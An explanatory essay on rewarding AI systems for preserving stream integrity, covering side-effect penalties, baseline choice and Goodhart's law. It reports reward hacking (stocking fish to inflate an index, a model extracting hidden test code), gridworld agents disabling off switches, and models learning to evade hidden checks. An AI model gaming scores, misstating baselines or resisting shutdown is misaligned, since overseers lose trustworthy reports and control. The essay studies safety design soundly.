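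*Designing Autonomy* (2017), Inhabiting the Anthropocene's review of the paper, makes a similar objection by comparing the system with a driverless car. The car has a clear goal, to reach a destination, and clear constraints, such as staying on the road. Cantrell and colleagues specify neither for the wildness creator. The review asks whether the system could kill some members of a species or reduce their fertility if that species became far more common than the rest. The system could also pursue different goals, such as saving rare species, keeping common ones common or supplying people with what they need from the ecosystem. Galaz and Mouazen's 2017 reply to the paper, *‘New Wilderness’ Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, points out that choosing among such goals is a matter of values.

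The review also raises the problem that species might adapt to a machine that responds to them, which a fixed rule would largely avoid. Species can evolve quickly in response to people. Heavy fishing, for example, can change the age at which fish mature. If the system gave extra water to plants that showed signs of drought, selection could favour plants that wilted early. The machine would then be shaping the evolution of the species whose independence it was supposed to protect.

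Nobody could easily check whether the wildness creator was succeeding. People would eventually be unable to understand its methods, and its ecosystems would become unlike any that people had created or sustained. Zhang and Cantrell see this as part of the attraction, because a place is wild in their sense when people have no model that explains it. But without such a model, an ecologist counting fish would have no list of expected species to compare them with. Fioretti objects that such a machine would prevent people from learning how nature works, and wants humans to keep direct control of any restoration technology. Limits on what the machine may touch would be easier to enforce than a goal of wildness, because an inspector can see whether a gate has moved without knowing why the machine moved it.

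## What would an AI do if it were rewarded for preserving integrity?

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which they learn by trial and error from a number called a reward. People can use the reward to get such a system to preserve a stream's integrity in two ways. They can give it another task, such as supplying water, and subtract points for damage to the stream, or they can make the stream's integrity score the goal. In the first case, the AI's behavior depends heavily on the baseline against which damage is measured. In the second, it may be easier for the AI to raise the score than to improve the stream.

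### Subtracting points for side effects

A robot that earns its reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add a penalty for changing the world:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

Here d is the distance between the world as it is and a baseline, and β is a weight the designer chooses. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the second or two the robot would save. A flat ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot cook from breaking eggs for an omelette, but a penalty still allows it when the reward for the omelette is larger.

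Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- the starting state, which is the world as it was when the agent began;
- inaction, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then;
- stepwise inaction, which is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until its latest step and then done nothing.

They tested these in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal square just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, eaten sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent knocked the dish off to stop the customer from eating it. The researchers call this interference.

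In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken under the inaction baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points and then put the vase back on to break, a behavior called offsetting.

| Baseline | Did the agent leave the sushi alone? | Did the agent leave the vase safe? |
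|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes |

These results are for the researchers' preferred measure of distance, in the version that also penalizes delay. Stepwise inaction passes both tests because the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. On its own, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action, and compare the two futures.

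### How far is the world from its baseline?

A simple measure of distance is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase might as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead use relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of the world:

d(s; b) = (1/N) × Σₓ max[R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0]

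N is the number of possible states, s is the current state and b is the baseline. R(b, x) is how readily the agent could get from b to state x. It ranges from 0, if the agent could never get there, to 1, if it certainly could without delay.

Suppose three species of fish live in one lake and nowhere else, and an AI could wipe out any species but never bring one back. Each species is either alive or extinct, so the lake has eight possible states. Ignoring delay, the AI can at first reach all eight. After one extinction it can reach only four, so d is 0.5. After a second it can reach two, and d is 0.75. After the third it can reach only the state in which all three are extinct, and d is 0.875.

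The penalty grows with the damage, as intended. But the first extinction adds 0.5 and the last only 0.125, and few ecologists would treat the last surviving species as the least important. The formula counts the AI's remaining options without accounting for what matters in a lake. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

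Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalize the idea in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, and the penalty measures how much an action changes its ability to achieve them:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is how much of goal i the agent could achieve afterwards. Suppose that after doing nothing it could achieve 10, 10 and 20 units of three goals, and after some action 10, 4 and 24. The sizes of the changes add up to 10. Turner and colleagues divide this by 40, the total after doing nothing, which gives 0.25, and multiply it by a weight, by default 0.67. The action therefore reduces a task reward of 1 by about 0.17.

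The extra goals can be random, and in one gridworld five of them were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the abilities to achieve different goals are linked, just as breaking a factory's equipment interferes with making almost anything.

The penalty also counts gains in ability, such as the rise from 20 to 24. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on increases what it can do. Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour in all three of the loss-only versions they tested under the inaction baseline. They add that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements. An AI might be penalized for reopening a blocked river channel, for example.

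*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead proposes rewarding an agent for remaining able to perform tasks that people might set later, without giving it a reason to interfere with others. All these methods protect a river only indirectly, to the extent that damaging it would limit what an agent could still do.

### From gridworlds to language models

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could calculate their exact measure in a world much more complex than a grid, because it compares every possible state with every other. Recent work has kept the penalty but changed what it measures.

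Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, name limits of attainable utility preservation. The method requires working out the best that the agent could do on every extra goal, gives no principled way to choose the weight, and offers no guarantee about how often things will go wrong. They replace the extra goals with "overseers", which can be smaller AI models, simple checks or anything else that produces a score. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's two scores.

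The weight, λ, then changes with experience:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. If α is 0.05, a complete failure raises the weight by 0.95η and each harmless action lowers it by 0.05η, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one failure. Overman and Bayati tested the method on software repairs, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent set up to misbehave, and on text-based games that gave the agent chances to act unethically. In both tests, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target.

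A conservation agency could in principle use a fish survey as one of the overseers. But the guarantee holds only if a cautious enough agent stops causing losses, and a stream may decline even if the AI does nothing. If every year of decline counted as a loss, λ would keep rising until the AI always chose the default, and the stream would still decline. A tolerated average of 5 percent is also a poor safeguard against extinction, because extinction has to happen only once.

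Penalties can also reduce useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. Penalizing harmful favours cut the rate of harm in situations designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the share of requested favours that the agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent. Automatic feedback on errors caused by earlier favours showed some promise for making agents safer without making them less helpful. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) points out that total shutdown satisfies any limit on risk but provides no service.

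Such training is still unusual for language models. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have looked for side effects much more when testing language-model agents than when training them.

Another recent change is to measure people's options instead of the AI's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) rates a person's power by how well they could attain each of many possible goals. It raises each chance of success to an exponent greater than 1, then adds up the results. If the exponent is 2, one certain goal counts as 1, while two goals with a 50% chance each count as 0.25 apiece, or 0.5 together. A fish could then matter because someone might want to catch or see it, but it would still have no weight apart from human goals.

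### One stream and three baselines

Suppose a stream scores 44 on Karr's index. It scored 58 before people farmed its valley, and it will fall to 38 as a nearby town grows, unless someone prevents the growth. An AI manages the valley's water. Its task is to supply existing customers, but it can also refuse new connections, which would stop the town from growing. If it cut off the farms and mills as well, the stream would eventually return to 58.

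The last three columns of this table give the distance, which is the number of points between the stream's final score and the baseline. The penalty is β times this distance.

| What the AI does | Final score | Starting state (44) | Inaction (38) | Before farming (58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the town grow | 38 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| Refuses new connections | 44 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Cuts off existing users too | 58 | 14 | 20 | 0 |

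Under the starting-state baseline, the AI has a reason to limit the town's growth. Refusing new connections doesn't hurt its performance on its own task, and lets it avoid a penalty for a decline that other people would cause. This is the same as the sushi problem, with new residents in place of the hungry customer.

Under the inaction baseline, the AI does best to let the stream decline. If it kept the score at 44, it would be penalized for the 6 points the stream would have lost without its help. Counting only declines would remove that penalty, but the AI would still have no reason to help.

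If the baseline is the old score of 58, the AI has a reason to undo existing human uses. How far it goes depends on β, because cutting off its customers means failing at its task. If it loses 30 units of reward for that failure, it gains by moving from 44 to 58 only if 14β is more than 30, which means β must be above about 2.1. Someone has to decide how many points on a fish index are worth a farm's water supply, which a fish survey doesn't measure.

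Stepwise inaction leads to the same choice as inaction here. Each year the AI compares acting with doing nothing that year, and doing nothing never carries a penalty. The town's effect becomes part of the baseline as it happens, much as each generation of fisheries scientists in Pauly's account accepted the stocks it inherited. The AI is still penalized for any damage it causes, at the time it causes it, but nobody is penalized for the damage the town does.

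### Whose influence does the baseline remove?

The starting-state baseline closely resembles an agency's first ecological survey, kept as a fixed standard, and it has the same drawbacks.

The inaction baseline and Karr's both describe a place as it would be without some influence. The inaction baseline removes only the AI's influence, while Karr's expectations for a site "in the absence of human influences" also remove the effects of the town, the farms and the mills. In the valley, the inaction baseline is 38 and Karr's is near 58.

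The two fields also treat people in opposite ways. In the sushi test, the agent should let the customer eat, whereas Karr's index is designed to detect human influence, including fishing and land clearing. An AI that used Karr's baseline in a side-effect penalty would therefore count ordinary human activity as damage and have an incentive to interfere with it, which Krakovna and colleagues tried to prevent.

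The baselines also differ in the evidence behind them. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Nobody has such a model of a valley, so the AI or its designers would have to predict how the town would have grown and how the fish would have responded. If the AI makes the prediction, it benefits from being pessimistic. Suppose it plans to divert some water, which will lower the final score from 38 to 35. If it can persuade people that the stream would have ended up at 34 anyway, a penalty that counts only declines from the baseline will be zero.

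Even "doing nothing" can be unclear. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so spilling coffee inside the car counts as harmless compared with doing nothing. The same problem arises with an AI that has run a dam's gates for ten years. If it does nothing, the gates stay where they are and the next storm may flood the valley, so almost anything it does could look good by comparison.

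In a 2017 proposal that Krakovna and colleagues discuss, Armstrong and Levinstein instead define inaction as the AI never having been switched on. For the dam, that might mean human operators running the gates. This comparison is more sensible, but it requires guessing ten years of the operators' decisions.

### Twenty points from eleven fish

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that a side-effect penalty uses the baseline to measure and limit an agent's impact, not to judge its performance. If the designers drop the separate task and reward the AI only for the stream's score, the AI has a reason to raise that score by whatever means is easiest.

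Station 6, the farmland stream in Indiana that Karr rated poor, originally scored 32. It had no darters, sunfish, suckers, intolerant species or top carnivores, so it earned only 1 point on each of those five metrics. If an AI stocked the stream with enough of these fish to earn 5 points on each, and the other seven metrics stayed the same, the score would rise by 5 × 4 = 20 points. The new total of 52 is good on Karr's scale, even though the water and the stream bed would be unchanged.

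This would take only about eleven fish, provided the survey caught all of them. The estimate is rough because it uses the criteria for the Embarras River, which were written for a different basin. Under those criteria, a sample scores 5 points on each of five metrics if it has three species of darter, two of sunfish, two of sucker, three intolerant species and more than 5 percent top carnivores. Karr lists the banded darter, the longear sunfish and the northern hogsucker as intolerant, so each counts towards two metrics, and one fish from each of seven species would be enough for the first four. The original sample had 63 fish, so also adding four smallmouth bass would make the bass 4 of 74, or 5.4 percent.

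The other metrics would probably change too, but the changes might roughly cancel out. The number of species would rise from 6 to 14, which could add another 2 points, while the share of insect-eating minnows would fall from 43 to 36 percent, which could take 2 away.

Most of the new fish might soon die, because the stream presumably lacked them for a reason. The AI could release more just before the next survey. Restoring the channel and waiting for fish to return could take years, and the score might stay low for most of that time. Karr and colleagues would not say the stocked stream has integrity, since it can't maintain these fish, but the AI's reward depends only on the score.

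### When a measure becomes a target

This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Darters are normally evidence of a clean stream bed because silt drives them away. If someone releases darters to raise the count, their presence is no longer evidence that the bed is clean.

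The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more capable. A weak system might try a few ways to raise the score and happen to choose a useful one, such as planting trees on the banks. A stronger system compares many more plans, including cheap ones that its designers never thought of.

Current AI models exploit the way people score them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

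The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 when it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR also warns that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. The result is a good reason not to assume that an AI in charge of a stream would ignore an easy way to raise its score, though it doesn't show that the AI would buy fish.

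### What CAPTAIN earned its reward for

*Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) describes CAPTAIN, a reinforcement learning system that chooses areas to protect within a limited budget. The researchers trained it in simulated landscapes where human disturbance increases, the climate changes and species die out. In separate experiments, they rewarded it for preventing extinctions, for preserving species with a high economic value, or for the amount of area it protected, but not for integrity in Karr's sense.

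When rewarded for preventing extinctions and given a full survey at every step, the system protected on average 26 percent more species than random choices did. When rewarded for area, it protected 27.6 percent more map cells than random choices did, but 13.6 percent more species were lost because it bought the cheapest cells regardless of what lived in them. The reward for economic value gave a result in between, with species losses 10.9 percent lower than under random choices.

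The area experiment is an example of Goodhart's law. CAPTAIN did exactly what its reward specified, but the species did worse than if it had chosen places to protect at random. Governments face a similar incentive. Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal framework calls for protecting 30 percent of the world's land and inland waters, and 30 percent of its seas, by 2030. Silvestro and colleagues warn that area targets can encourage governments to protect places that nobody wanted to exploit anyway.

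Even the number of species inside protected areas is only a stand-in for survival. In one simulation, the areas that CAPTAIN chose contained 447 species, but only 421 survived, because protection didn't stop the climate from changing. The simulation could reward the system for survival because the computer tracks every individual, but in a real landscape people would have to rely on surveys.

Poor data alone did little harm. CAPTAIN still protected 24.9 percent more species than random choices did when its surveys recorded only whether a species was present and were about as inaccurate as volunteers' surveys. But those errors were unrelated to the system's goal, whereas the errors caused by stocked fish always favour the AI, so taking more samples doesn't average them out.

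### Can better scoring prevent this?

Keeping the metrics separate would prevent eclipsing, but it wouldn't stop the stocking, which improves five metrics at once. A stricter rule would reward the AI only for improving the stream's worst metric. After the stocking at Station 6, omnivores would still make up 36 of the 74 fish, or 49 percent, so that metric would stay at 1 and the AI would earn nothing for adding the eleven fish.

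But the AI might then net the omnivores out of the stream. Adding measures that are hard to improve without restoring the habitat would help, such as the amount of silt on the bed along the whole stream. If the AI had to clean several kilometres of gravel to earn its reward, gaming the measure would be nearly the same as restoring the habitat. If silt were measured only at one known spot, the AI could dump a load of clean gravel there.

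Another remedy is to hide some of the measures from the AI. Karr wrote that the ages, growth and breeding success of fish can be valuable evidence, though studying them in detail takes too much laboratory work for routine surveys. An agency could check them occasionally without telling the AI. A stream that had gained seven species, but had only one adult and no young of each, would look suspicious.

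But a capable AI might discover what is hidden. In some of the cheating that METR found, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Hidden measures can also become less reliable with use. If the agency retrains the AI every time a check catches it stocking adult fish, the AI may learn to stock young fish too. METR similarly worries that future models that appear to behave better may only have learned to avoid detection. A hidden measure therefore works best as an occasional audit that never feeds back into the reward, but then someone has to decide what to do when the AI fails it.

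Designers could also reward a range instead of a maximum. If every score from 48 to 60 earned the same reward, the AI would have no reason to push the stream from 52 to 60 by extreme means. Quantilization, a method Krakovna and colleagues mention, has a similar aim. The agent chooses from its better options instead of always taking the best one. Suppose an AI ranks 100 plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top ten. If only one of the ten is a stocking plan, the chance of stocking falls from near certainty to one in ten.

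Neither method is enough when cheating is easy. Stocking the eleven fish raises Station 6's score to 52, well inside the range, and all ten of the top plans might be variations on stocking. A range helps more with the baseline problem. If people in the valley accept any score from 38 to 58, the AI has no reason to stop the town from growing or to shut down the farms, but those people would have to accept that the stream might stay at 38.

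People should choose the baseline themselves, because an AI that chose its own could pick one it already met. In the valley, it could choose 38 and do nothing. The people affected will often disagree. *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, an undated preprint by Silvestro, Goria and colleagues from the team behind CAPTAIN, proposes including them by showing local groups alternative plans and adding their responses to the system's reward. A separate weight would set how much those responses count against the biological targets.

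They argue against averaging the responses. Suppose three groups rate one plan 9, 9 and 0 out of 10, and another plan 5, 5 and 5. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5, but it gives one group nothing. The preprint proposes choosing the plan whose lowest rating is highest, which here is the second. This protects minorities, but it can also give a lot of power to a group that rates nearly everything at zero. They have not yet tried the method with real communities. They suggest using language models to play local people while engineers adjust the software, but never as a substitute for asking the local people themselves.

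Letting people choose the AI's target score doesn't limit how the AI reaches it. Even if residents carefully agreed on a target of 52, the AI could still reach it by stocking the stream. The most direct protection is a rule about means, such as a ban on releasing or removing fish without a warden's permission. The warden might sometimes agree, for instance if the gravel had recovered but a dam kept the darters from returning. To catch an AI that stocked the stream without permission, the warden would only have to check for deliveries of fish.
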